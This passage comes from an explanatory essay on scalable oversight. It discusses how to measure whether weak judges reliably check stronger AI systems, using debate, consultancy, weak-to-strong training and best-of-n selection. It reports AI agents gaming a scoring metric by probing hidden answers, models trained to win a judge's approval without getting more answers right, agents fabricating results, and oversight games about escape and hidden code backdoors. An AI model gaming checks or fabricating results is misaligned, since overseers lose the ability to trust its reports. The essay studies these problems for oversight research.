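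They ran simulations with language models in both roles, but without the prescribed checks that the theorem needs. Claude Haiku 4.5, the judge, questioned the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 about its answers. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the judge accepted 67% of the correct first answers and 15% of the wrong ones. On the harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct ones and 32% of the wrong ones. The second difference could be due to chance, but even if the true rates are equal, repetition would not make the judge more reliable on those questions.

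### When the experts settle it themselves

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) require much less of the judge. Two models that disagree look for the crux, which is the premise or step that causes their disagreement, and either may adopt the other's answer. After up to five turns, the judge reads the discussion and gives a verdict.

The researchers tested this on 620 difficult questions where exactly one of the two models was right at first. The judges were two much weaker models, and the figures below are averages over two pairs of advisers and three sets of questions.

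| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.6% |
| Debate, with each adviser defending its first answer | 49.2% |
| Separate advice from both, with no discussion | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 62.1% |
| Always taking the stronger adviser's first answer | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of judge, advisers and question set. Debate did no better than tossing a coin between the advisers' two answers. However, disagreement resolution works mostly by taking the decision away from the judge. The advisers reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and when they did, one of the judges, GPT-4o-mini, gave the agreed answer 605 times out of 607.

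The theory behind the method assumes that the judge almost always accepts an agreed answer, and that when the advisers still disagree, her chance of picking the right one falls towards 1/2 as her ability falls to zero. Jiang and colleagues prove that a sufficiently weak judge will do at least as well with this method as with debate, provided that the advisers' confidence is a reasonable guide to whether they are right. This result compares the two methods but sets no minimum reliability for either. If both advisers settle on the wrong answer, which the authors call an agreement trap, the judge will almost certainly accept it. The result also assumes that the advisers are generally honest, so it does not cover a model that argues for a false answer on purpose.

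The judge's reliability thus comes almost entirely from the advisers, so it changes when the advisers change. Average accuracy was 56.5% with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and 67.6% with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. With the first pair, the judge would have been right 64.4% of the time if she had ignored the discussion and always taken Claude's first answer. Claude did better than GPT-4o on all three sets of questions, so she could probably have learned which one to follow from a record of their past answers to similar questions. But that record would help her only if someone knew the correct answers to those questions.

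## Improvement over the judge's baseline and absolute accuracy

Disagreement resolution counted as a success because it beat debate, although the weak judges were right only 62% of the time. In most experiments on scalable oversight, researchers likewise report success as an improvement over a baseline. Jiang and colleagues also tried stronger judges with one pair of advisers. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the stronger ones. A researcher can use these differences to choose a method for each judge, but the legal reviewer's employer can't learn from them how often a judge would be right.

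Requiring that help improve on the judge's unaided accuracy is a resource-relative standard. A judge who is right 55% of the time on her own passes if she reaches 60% with help, while one who is right 90% of the time on her own fails if help leaves her at 90%. Goldman's maximising version of the standard asked the judge to do the best she could, whereas experimenters usually ask only that she do better than she did alone.

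### Sandwiching

Research on how people could supervise a system that knows more than they do requires a way to tell whether the supervision worked. In 2021 the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed "sandwiching", which uses tasks where a model is more capable than non-experts but less capable than experts. The non-experts work with the model and try to match the experts, who take no part except to supply the ground truth.

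Bowman and colleagues ran an early test of this idea in 2022, using two tasks. Participants had too little time for one and too little knowledge for the other. People who could talk to a language model did better than either people or the model alone, which is a clear success by a relative standard. Recchia and colleagues later reanalysed the data and found that, on the specialised exam questions, participants who had more than one exchange with the model were less likely to answer correctly. Part of the improvement may have a less encouraging explanation, which is that people mostly answered the questions they knew and copied the model on the rest.

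That strategy can work well. Suppose someone knows the answers to 30% of a set of four-option questions and guesses the rest, so she gets 47.5% right on her own. The model gets 70% right, both on the questions she knows and on the ones she doesn't. If she copies the model whenever she doesn't know the answer, she gets 79% right (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.70), which beats both of them, even though she hasn't assessed any of the model's answers. If the model answered correctly every question she knows, the same strategy would do no better than the model alone.

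For their first experiment, Recchia and colleagues chose subjects that few participants would know. Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%. That is enough if the standard is to improve on the unaided judge, but it falls short of the model's 75% and of a fixed standard of 80%.

Still, the participants' judgements gave some indication of whether the model's first answer was right. Each of the 192 participants saw exactly one question on which that answer was wrong, and 72 of them got the question right anyway. The overall score implies that they were right about 82% of the time when the model's first answer was right. If an employer had used only the first answers that participants ended up agreeing with, about 80% of them would have been correct, compared with 75% if nobody had checked.

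It is unclear how long this skill would last. In 20 of the 72 cases, the model supported the right answer when the participant asked. In 40 others, the participant caught the model contradicting itself or worked out the answer by questioning the model in several ways. A model that told a consistent false story would be harder to catch.

Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before they talked to it. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments did not significantly increase the improvement in accuracy. The arguments did seem to help on the questions the model had got wrong.

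People had much more time in a second experiment, in which Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer 48 questions each over several weeks. The freelancers saw GPT-4's answer to each question, which was again right 75% of the time, and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. The half who also received the model's suggestions about what to look up were right 73% of the time, compared with 74% for the others. Their research made the freelancers more confident in GPT-4's answers even when those answers were wrong. Recchia and colleagues attributed this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what a person already believes.

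Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. So there was practically no improvement over the unaided judge, if "unaided" means having a search engine and 20 minutes. The same 74% would probably have looked like a large gain over people who answered on the spot.

Two of those ten people were right 90% and 88% of the time, more often than any of the 106 people in the main experiment. Two others were right only 50% and 58% of the time. No group's average would meet a fixed standard of 80%, but the two most accurate researchers would. An employer might learn more from finding out how those two worked than from comparing the averages.

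The model alone is generally the harder baseline to beat. Recchia and colleagues cite a review by Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI systems. On average, the person and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and adding a person typically lowered performance when the AI was better.

### Debate against consultancy

Researchers who test debate usually compare it with consultancy, which Michael and colleagues introduced in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge questions the adviser. The experimenters assign the adviser the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always agreed would be right 50% of the time. Debate adds an opponent, and the difference in the judge's accuracy between the two methods measures how much the opponent helps the judge.

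In the early experiments, the judge had to answer questions about a story that only the advisers could read. Michael and colleagues found that human judges did better with debate than with consultancy. Zhang and colleagues attributed many of the errors in consultancy to the consultant obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found a similar advantage for debate with language models as advisers. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that the advantage shrinks when the judge can read the story too, so some of it probably came from debaters quoting passages that the judge couldn't see.

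Kenton and colleagues (2024) used weak language models as judges and added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and reasoning about images. Debate's advantage over consultancy was smaller on these tasks, and debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone. A relative standard would therefore favour debate when the advisers have information the judge lacks, but would be inconclusive when they don't.

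Debate's advantage over consultancy is poor evidence that a judge meets a fixed standard, because the advantage can grow without her becoming more accurate with debate. Khan and colleagues found that judges agreed more often with stronger consultants, and so became less accurate. Suppose a judge is right 75% of the time with debate and 65% of the time with consultancy. If more persuasive consultants lower her accuracy with consultancy to 55%, debate's advantage doubles from 10 points to 20, though her accuracy with debate hasn't changed.

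Consultancy is also an unrealistically bad source of advice, since few real advisers argue for the wrong answer half the time. In "open consultancy", the adviser argues for whichever answer it prefers. Kenton and colleagues found that debate had no consistent overall advantage over open consultancy, although debate did help when the adviser's answer was wrong. In 2025 Recchia and colleagues knew of no published experiment in which human judges did better with an oversight protocol than with open consultancy from a modern frontier model.

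Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, tested debate and ordinary consultancy in five experiments with 507 people. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued over claims about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. About half the participants began with a false belief about the general topic, for example that supersonic aircraft had never existed. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% with debate. With consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

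The debate group improved by 16 points, but it started below chance. If its members had ignored the debate and guessed at random, their expected score would still have risen from 41% to 50%. The percentages fit 53 correct answers out of 92 after the debate, and a group of that size would do at least that well by guessing about 9% of the time. The two groups' final scores differ by only 9 points, so much of the 19-point gap between their changes comes from their different starting scores.

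Confidence helped somewhat to identify the better judgements. Carro and colleagues pooled people who had read debates alone with people who would go on to discuss them in groups, and 61% of this pool were right after the debate. Of the 28% who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, 75% were right. When the researchers combined several people's answers and weighted them by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, but neither this method nor selecting the most confident people reached 80%.

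Carro and colleagues also had language models judge debates on the same claims. Here are some of the results, alongside those for people who judged alone.

| Judge | Before debate | After debate | Change | Improves? | At least 80%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% | +16.3 | yes | no |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% | +5.6 | yes | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% | −0.5 | no | yes |
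| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% | −6.3 | no | no |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% | −24.8 | no | no |

People improved most, but after the debate they were right less often than every model here except Gemma. The comparison is not quite fair because the study deliberately included many people with false beliefs, while these models answered from what they already knew. When the researchers instructed models to hold true or false beliefs about each topic, so that they too started near 50%, debate raised Gemini 2.5 Pro to 60.1% and GPT-4o from 53.8% to 60.9%. Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 hardly changed.

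Debate therefore contributed nothing to Gemini's 91.3%, and an employer could have had the same reliability without it. That matters to someone testing debate, but the employer has no reason to mind where the reliability comes from, as long as it holds on his own questions.

### A critic who may agree

In both consultancy and ordinary debate, some adviser has to defend a wrong answer. Elasky and colleagues avoided this by letting a stronger model propose its own answer, which a critic could endorse or attack. A weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. The tasks were 976 programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles, which a computer can mark. The baseline was open consultancy, in which the proposer defends its answer and there is no critic.

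They reported macro-F1 instead of accuracy. For each verdict, "correct" or "incorrect", the F1 score is twice the number of times the judge gave it rightly, divided by the sum of the number of times she gave it and the number of times it was the right verdict. Macro-F1 is the average of the two scores. In the legal reviewer's first batch, F1 is 0.91 for "correct" (1,440 / 1,580) and 0.67 for "incorrect" (280 / 420), so her macro-F1 is 0.79. A rubber stamp, who always answers "correct", gets 0.89 and 0, which average 0.44. Their accuracies are only six points apart, at 86% and 80%. Macro-F1 is therefore low for judges who almost always give the same verdict, which is a real danger with consultancy because it inclines judges to agree with the consultant.

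The critic raised macro-F1 by 14 to 16 points for three of the five model pairs and made no clear difference for the other two. In the three pairs that improved, the judge's false-acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 points, and the judge rejected about as many correct answers as before. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than from later rounds of argument.

In the two pairs without a gain, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. The judge also tended to summarise what the critic said instead of checking it. One of these judges did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts under consultancy, but in only 16% to 31% with a critic. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation for the lack of gain as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs.

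In the successful pairs, the judge's final score was within three points of the critic's. An employer with a fixed standard should first check whether the critic meets it, because the judge is unlikely to do much better than the critic. A gain of 14 points doesn't show whether the standard is met, since it could take a judge from 0.50 to 0.64 or from 0.80 to 0.94.

One of the gains also depended heavily on the wording of the judge's instructions, falling from 14.0 points to 7.3 with a simpler prompt. The judge's score with the critic barely changed, but its score under consultancy rose. Under a standard that required a ten-point improvement, the method would pass with one prompt and fail with the other, although the judge was about equally reliable with the critic in both cases.

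### Performance gap recovered

A weak judge can also supervise a stronger model by labelling examples for it to learn from. In this setting, accepting the judge's verdicts means training the strong model on those labels. Researchers then test the strong model.

Burns and colleagues (2023) called the hoped-for result weak-to-strong generalization. They trained a GPT-4-level student on labels from a much weaker GPT-2-level teacher. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), the student recovered a substantial fraction of the performance gap between the two, although its training rewarded it for reproducing the teacher's labels, including the mistakes. Theorists usually explain this by some advantage the student has. It may be able to represent more than the teacher can, or the researchers may stop its training before it absorbs the teacher's errors.

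The usual measure of success is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (result − weak baseline) / (strong ceiling − weak baseline)

The weak baseline is the teacher's own performance. The strong ceiling is what the strong model achieves after training on correct labels. In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a student scores 0 if it only matches its teacher and 1 if it does as well as it can.

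Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the student recovers 0.8 of the gap between the teacher and the ceiling (a PGR of 0.8). The student is then right 84% of the time if the ceiling is 90% (60 + 0.8 × 30), but only 68% if the ceiling is 70% (60 + 0.8 × 10). Under a fixed standard of 80%, the student passes in the first case and fails in the second, even though its PGR is the same.

One can also work backwards from a fixed standard *c*. With a weak baseline *w* and a strong ceiling *s*, the student must recover at least

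(*c* − *w*) / (*s* − *w*)

of the gap. To reach 80% from a baseline of 60%, that is 0.67 when the ceiling is 90%. When the ceiling is 70%, it is 2, so even a method that did as well as correct labels would fall far short.

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, uses PGR to compare human and AI researchers. The task was to train a 4-billion-parameter model to tell which of two chat replies is better, using labels from a model about an eighth its size. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for a total of 800 hours and reached 0.97.

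By a relative standard this was a very good result, because the student did almost as well as it would have with correct labels. But we can't tell from a PGR of 0.97 whether the student would meet a fixed standard, because it could be right 89% of the time or 69% of the time, depending on the ceiling. Anthropic also reports that the best method had a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding. When the researchers tried one of the top methods on the much larger Claude Sonnet 4, it improved the result by half a point, which was within the noise.

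Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, both to test the student and to train the comparison model that sets the ceiling, so overseers who lack them cannot calculate it for the task they care about. Wen and colleagues' agents exploited the scoring to work out some of the hidden answers, changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR went up. According to Anthropic, the researchers detected and disqualified entries that involved cheating.

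The choice of baseline matters a great deal here too. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) measures the student's improvement over its own performance before training, whereas PGR uses the teacher's performance as the baseline. The method trains a small network to predict, from the weak teacher's internal activity, whether each label is correct. The student then learns only from the labels with the highest scores. The table gives four of the paper's results, with the last column calculated from the reported accuracies. The first three rows are for general-knowledge questions and the last is for competition mathematics.

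| Student and its training | Accuracy | Gap recovered from untrained student | Gap recovered from weak teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2-13B, randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% | 12% | 83% |
| OLMo2-13B, trusted weak labels | 80.9% | 96% | 99% |
| Qwen3-14B, trusted weak labels | 87.1% | 101% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, trusted weak labels | 22.0% | 93% | 95% |

A student trained on a weaker teacher's labels was right 74.7% of the time. The teacher was right only 43.1% of the time, but the student had been right 73.8% of the time before training, and correct labels would have raised that to 81.2%. The student therefore recovered 83% of the gap measured from the teacher's accuracy, or 12% measured from its own accuracy before training. Most of the 83% was ability the student already had, so the untrained student is the better baseline for measuring what the weak labels contributed.

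The mathematics student had a high relative score but low absolute accuracy. It recovered more than 90% of the gap on either measure, but was right only 22% of the time. Correct labels would have raised its accuracy only to 22.9%, so the supervision was nearly as good as it could be. The student's answers to such problems would still need checking before anyone relied on them.

A fixed standard for the labels might have led to a bad decision. In mathematics, only 69% of the trusted labels were correct, compared with 98% for general knowledge. A rule against training on any set of labels less than 80% correct would have excluded the mathematics labels, although training on them helped almost as much as training on correct ones. When verdicts are accepted for use in training, it makes more sense to apply the fixed standard to the student's performance.

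Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a mathematical reason why the labels' accuracy is a poor guide to the student's. They study students that learn by a linear rule, and measure mistakes by squared error. In one of their examples, two groups of teachers have the same average error of 5, but the student's error is 3 with one group and 6 with the other. The difference depends on whether the teachers' largest errors are of a kind the student can learn, because it filters out those it can't. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data alone, however plentiful, can't in general show whether training on weak labels will help, so one needs at least some correct labels. Language models don't learn by a linear rule, so these results may not carry over to them exactly.

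They also show that a student can beat its teachers' combined labels without beating the best single teacher, or without matching a student trained on correct labels. None of these achievements guarantees another, so anyone who reports that a student "outperformed its supervision" should say which comparison they mean.

### The case for relative measures

A relative measure is the right way to assess what a method adds, because absolute accuracy also depends on the judge's own knowledge and the difficulty of the questions. Without a baseline, Gemini 2.5 Pro's 91.3% accuracy after debates could wrongly suggest that debate works very well.

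Experimenters also choose that difficulty. Recchia and colleagues picked questions so that the model would be right 75% of the time, and Elasky and colleagues looked for the hardest tasks that a computer could mark. The same judges would have scored higher on easier questions. Passing an 80% standard on someone else's test is therefore weak evidence that a judge would pass it on the employer's contracts. A comparison of two methods on the same questions is less sensitive to such choices, although the effect of a simpler prompt shows that they still matter.

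Relative measures also allow fairer comparisons between judges who start at different levels. A judge who is right 95% of the time can't improve by ten points, but she can still halve her errors. If the ceiling is 100%, going from 60% to 80% and from 90% to 95% both close half the gap. Researchers need a scale of this kind to learn about future weak judges from current ones, because the questions and systems will be different.

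That use depends on gains carrying over from one setting to another, and so far they often haven't. The best method in Wen and colleagues' experiment recovered twice as much of the gap in mathematics as in coding, and Elasky and colleagues' critics helped three of five judges. The employer can reasonably use published gains to decide which methods to try. If his reviewer was right 86% of the time on the first batch, and he picks a critic that raised accuracy by seven points elsewhere, he might hope for 93%. But he would have to test the critic on a sample of his own contracts, with a lawyer's answers as ground truth, to find out whether the reviewer had improved at all.

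## Reliability as the capability gap grows

Suppose the employer finds a critic that helps, and starts to rely on his reviewer's marks. A year later, the supplier releases a much stronger version of the AI system. Its remaining errors are subtler, so even the reviewer's best method now misses more of them. Under the maximising version of a resource-relative standard, the required reliability falls to whatever she can still achieve. The standard therefore requires the least of her when the capability gap between her and the system is widest.

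This hardly matters when stronger systems need less checking, as they sometimes do. Suppose the employer wants 95% of accepted answers to be correct, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the correct ones. If the system is right 80% of the time, she can accept at most 19% of its wrong answers and still meet that target. If it is right 95% of the time, she can accept up to 90% of them, so the employer hardly needs her.

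Something similar happens with computer programs. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) ran more thorough tests on programs that had passed a benchmark's ordinary tests. A larger share of the passing programs were wrong when the model was weaker. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* reports that a stronger model's wrong programs are more likely to pass. Both findings can hold because a stronger model writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if all correct programs pass, a weak model that is right 40% of the time and has 10% of its wrong programs pass will have errors in 13% of its passing programs. A strong model that is right 90% of the time and has 30% of its wrong programs pass will have errors in 3%.

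But people usually give a stronger system harder tasks than before, including some that it seldom gets right. The base rate falls, and the truth ratio falls with it, as *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) shows for a checker that accepts every correct answer. If the checker also accepts 5% of the wrong ones, about 1% of the accepted answers are wrong when the system is right 80% of the time, but 83% are wrong when it is right only 1% of the time. To bring the 83% down to 5%, the checker's false-acceptance rate would have to fall to about 0.05%.

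### Several attempts at the same question

A system may also get more than one try. Suppose a judge accepts 5% of wrong answers, and the system submits 20 wrong answers to the same question. If her errors are independent, she rejects all 20 with probability 0.95²⁰, or 36%, so at least one passes with probability 64%. In general, with a false-acceptance rate *f* and *n* wrong answers, the probability is

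1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

To keep this below some limit *δ*, she needs a false-acceptance rate of at most 1 − (1 − *δ*)^(1/*n*), which is close to *δ*/*n* when *δ* is small.

| Wrong answers submitted | Chance that at least one passes, if *f* = 5% | *f* needed to keep that chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 20 | 64% | 0.26% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 0.05% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.005% |

The last column depends on how many attempts the system can make, not on what the judge can achieve, and the number of attempts may well grow as the system gets stronger.

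Earlier, extra attempts made no difference to the chance that an accepted answer was correct. That holds for a single task on which the system is equally likely to be right each time, but not across a mixture of tasks. According to *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves problems from the MATH benchmark 27% of the time on average, yet it almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. Suppose the legal system is always right on 80% of questions and always wrong on the other 20%, and can resubmit until the reviewer accepts an answer. Her truth ratio is 92.3% with one attempt, as before, but 82.8% with up to five. With unlimited attempts it is 80%, the same as if nobody had checked. The ratio falls because the system resubmits mostly on the questions it can't answer, which gives the reviewer more chances to accept a wrong answer.

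The 64% depends on her errors being independent. If the 20 answers all make the same mistake in different words, she will probably accept all or none of them, and the chance that at least one passes stays near 5%. However her errors are related, that chance can't exceed the sum of the separate chances. A false-acceptance rate of 0.25% therefore keeps it at or below 5% for 20 answers, as long as that rate applies to every answer she actually sees.

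A system that learns from each rejection can choose its next answer more cleverly, so its twentieth answer could have a much better chance of passing than its first. The bound on false passes in Zhang and colleagues' theory covers this case because it must hold even against a system that adapts to everything that has happened so far. If such a bound holds at 0.26%, the calculation for 20 answers works even when the answers aren't independent, but the judge's average record can't show that the bound holds.

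### Training against the judge

When developers train a system on a judge's verdicts, the system produces many answers, and training makes it more likely to give the kinds the judge approved. The effect is similar to generating many answers and keeping the judge's favourites.

In the first experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B, to give answers to school mathematics problems that the same model, acting as judge, would approve. Zhou kept the model from reasoning before it answered, so only 21% of its answers were correct at the start. Two rounds of training raised the judge's approval rate from 72% to 94%, but only 20% of the answers were then correct. The false-acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that the judge approved, rose from 65% to 91%. When Zhou rewarded correct answers instead, the approval rate did not inflate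 in this way.

The second experiment involved no training. A model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and Zhou selected among them using the judge's verdicts. With one candidate per problem, the judge's approval rate was 20 percentage points higher than the share of programs that worked. With 16 candidates, the difference was 59 points, while the share that worked rose only from 27% to 29%.

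Selection can even make the answers worse. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers a judge who gives each answer a score and picks the highest. Suppose correct answers score higher on average, but the scores of wrong answers vary more. With a few candidates, picking the highest score helps. With many, the winner is increasingly likely to be a wrong answer that happened to get an extreme score. If both sets of scores follow a bell curve, with means *μ* and standard deviations *σ*, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at roughly

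*n* = exp[(*μ*_correct − *μ*_wrong)² / 2(*σ*_wrong − *σ*_correct)²]

candidates. If the means differ by 1.5 and the standard deviations by 0.5, that is about 90.

Training can change a system's behaviour more than selection can. Picking the best of *n* answers can only return something the original system sometimes produces. If the system uses a particular trick once in 1,000 answers, a batch of 20 contains the trick about 2% of the time. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites a bound on how far such picking can shift the system's behaviour, and this bound grows only with the logarithm of *n*. Training can make the trick more common until the system uses it all the time, unless the developers limit how far the system may change.

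*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a toy example with three possible answers, whose true quality is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. Before training, the system gives them 49%, 49% and 2% of the time. The judge's score is partly spurious and is highest for the worst answer, but she seems to judge well at this stage because she prefers the first answer to the second and hardly ever sees the third. Training multiplies each answer's probability by exp(score/*λ*) and rescales the results so they add up to 1, where a smaller *λ* means stronger training. If the scores are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64 and *λ* is 0.02, the trained system gives the worst answer 86% of the time, and average quality falls from 0.74 to 0.47.

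An employer who tested his judge before such training would therefore have measured her reliability on the wrong errors. How much this matters depends on how often the system is wrong. Zhou points out that the judge's approval rate can exceed the system's accuracy by no more than the system's error rate. When the model could reason before answering, it was right 84% of the time, and approval exceeded accuracy by only 9 percentage points after training. The problem also does not always occur. In a repeat with another model, Gemma, approval rose without any gain in accuracy in three of five runs.

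### Measurements across the gap

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tested how the capability gap affects oversight by having language models play four games in which one side, the Guard, tries to oversee the other, the Houdini. They measured ability with Elo ratings, the system used in chess, in which a 400-point advantage gives a player ten-to-one odds of winning. Each model had a general rating, based on people's comparisons of chatbots, and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. The researchers fitted lines relating the game ratings to general ability, and used them to estimate the Guard's chances against a system 400 points above it.

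| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Spot a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has the highest success rate, but a judge who guessed would be right 50% of the time. A success rate of 9.4% in the wargame would meet the maximising version of the standard if nobody with the Guard's resources could do better.

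These estimates already allow for help from intermediate overseers. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which oversees a stronger one still. Every step has to succeed, so three steps that each work 90% of the time all succeed only 73% of the time. Engels and colleagues used the number of steps that gave the best result for each game. They also point out that small risks accumulate if people have to repeat the whole process. If each round carried a 5% risk of permanently losing control, the chance of still having control would fall below half after 14 rounds.

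The capability gap only partly explains the low figures. In debate and the wargame, the result depended mainly on the Guard's general ability, and the Houdini's made little difference. In the code game, stronger Houdinis won more often because more of their backdoors worked, but they were no better at hiding the ones that did. The estimates also come from fairly artificial games, in which the models were playing roles and many of the backdoors would have been obvious to a person.

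Zhou, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *FORMALJUDGE*, found a clearer decline in judges' accuracy and a method that seemed to avoid it. Their system, FormalJudge, uses a language model to break an instruction into small factual questions and answer them. A logic program then checks whether the answers meet all the requirements. In their example, an AI agent is told to book a trip to Paris with a budget of $800 and to start the hotel stay on the day the flight arrives. The agent spends $750, but it books a flight that arrives on 16 March and a hotel stay that starts on the 15th. A language model reading the whole record might overlook the mismatch, but the logic program will catch it once it has the two dates.

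The researchers tested whether judges could tell when agents had fabricated results, for example by creating a fake file instead of admitting failure. Judges and agents were all versions of Qwen-2.5, with 7 to 72 billion parameters. Ordinary language-model judges were right 78% to 85% of the time about the smallest agents, but only 62% to 71% about the largest. FormalJudge's accuracy stayed between 91% and 96%, and it exceeded 90% even when the smallest model judged the largest.

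FormalJudge's advantage was smaller on two other benchmarks, where Claude Opus 4.5 was the judge in every method. On one, which tests whether agents follow the user's requirements, FormalJudge correctly judged 71% of the smallest agent's attempts and 64% of the largest agent's, with higher figures for the agents in between. The ordinary judge scored 61% and 59%. Zhou and colleagues trace most of the remaining errors to the language model, which sometimes misses a requirement or misreads what the agent did, and the logic program can't correct either mistake.

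### Mistakes in common

"Right" in these tests means agreement with a majority vote of three frontier models, one of which was Claude Opus 4.5. If the three share a mistake, a judge that makes the same mistake is marked right. Shared mistakes may be fairly common. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on four-option multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

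Suppose a system is right 90% of the time, and a weaker judge accepts its answer whenever it matches her own. She is right 60% of the time, always on questions that the system also gets right. Out of 100 answers, she accepts 60 correct ones and rejects 30 correct ones. If she shares six of the system's ten mistakes, 91% of the answers she accepts are correct, compared with 90% if nobody had checked. If she shares only a third of the mistakes, the figure is 95%. Kim and colleagues found that a model used as a judge in this way overrates models weaker than itself and underrates stronger ones, because it marks the stronger models' correct answers wrong when its own answer is wrong. As the gap widens, such a judge rejects more correct answers and still accepts the mistakes she shares with the system.

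In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) asked nine models to judge answers by 39 others without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, and the correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84. This was partly because the more similar models were often more accurate, but a correlation of 0.35 to 0.65 remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model had scored higher on a multiple-choice version of the questions (51% against 41%).

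They also compared 130 models and found that mistakes become more alike as models become more capable. The study used multiple-choice questions and can't show what causes the trend. Newer models seem to fit it. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two responses was better. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same errors 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. By a standard formula, the three were equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges.

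A weaker judge may therefore still be useful, because she makes different mistakes. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between frontier models and smaller open-weight ones, compared with about 0.4 between frontier models. Adding five of the smaller models to a panel of six frontier models raised its majority-vote accuracy from 90% to 91.5%. The three frontier judges from different companies reached 93.3% without the smaller models, so different mistakes do not fully make up for lower accuracy.

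### Measuring a judge without an answer key

Where the gap is wide, there may be no experts who can supply the correct answers, so one could try to infer a judge's accuracy from how often she agrees with another judge. If two judges are each right with probability *a* on yes-or-no questions, and their errors are independent, they agree with probability *a*² + (1 − *a*)². If they agree 82% of the time, and both do better than guessing, each is right 90% of the time. But if their errors have a correlation of 0.44, the same 82% means each is right only 80% of the time. Someone who sees only the verdicts can't tell these cases apart.

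*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (2025) avoids assuming independence by looking for every set of accuracies logically consistent with the judges' answers. If two judges disagree on 18% of yes-or-no questions, for instance, at least one must be wrong on 9% or more. An employer who needs 95% accuracy from each then knows that at least one falls short, though not which. But this kind of test can't show that either judge is reliable, because even judges who agree completely could both be wrong every time.

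To approve a judge, the employer needs to know the correct answers to at least some of the questions it judges. He could get them by paying experts to spend much longer on a small sample, or by planting errors himself, as in the backdoor game. He knows where the planted errors are, but they may be easier to spot than the system's own mistakes.

The sample also has to be large if the required false-acceptance rate is low. To be 95% confident that a judge accepts fewer than 5% of wrong answers, a tester would need to see the judge reject 59 wrong answers in a row. To show that the rate is below 0.26%, the level needed against 20 attempts, the tester would need about 1,170. The tester also can't measure the judge on the same sample used to improve it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes developers who adjusted a judge's instructions until it agreed with people's labels 80% of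 the time on 15 sets of files. With the same instructions, it agreed only 51.9% of the time on the full collection of 54 sets.

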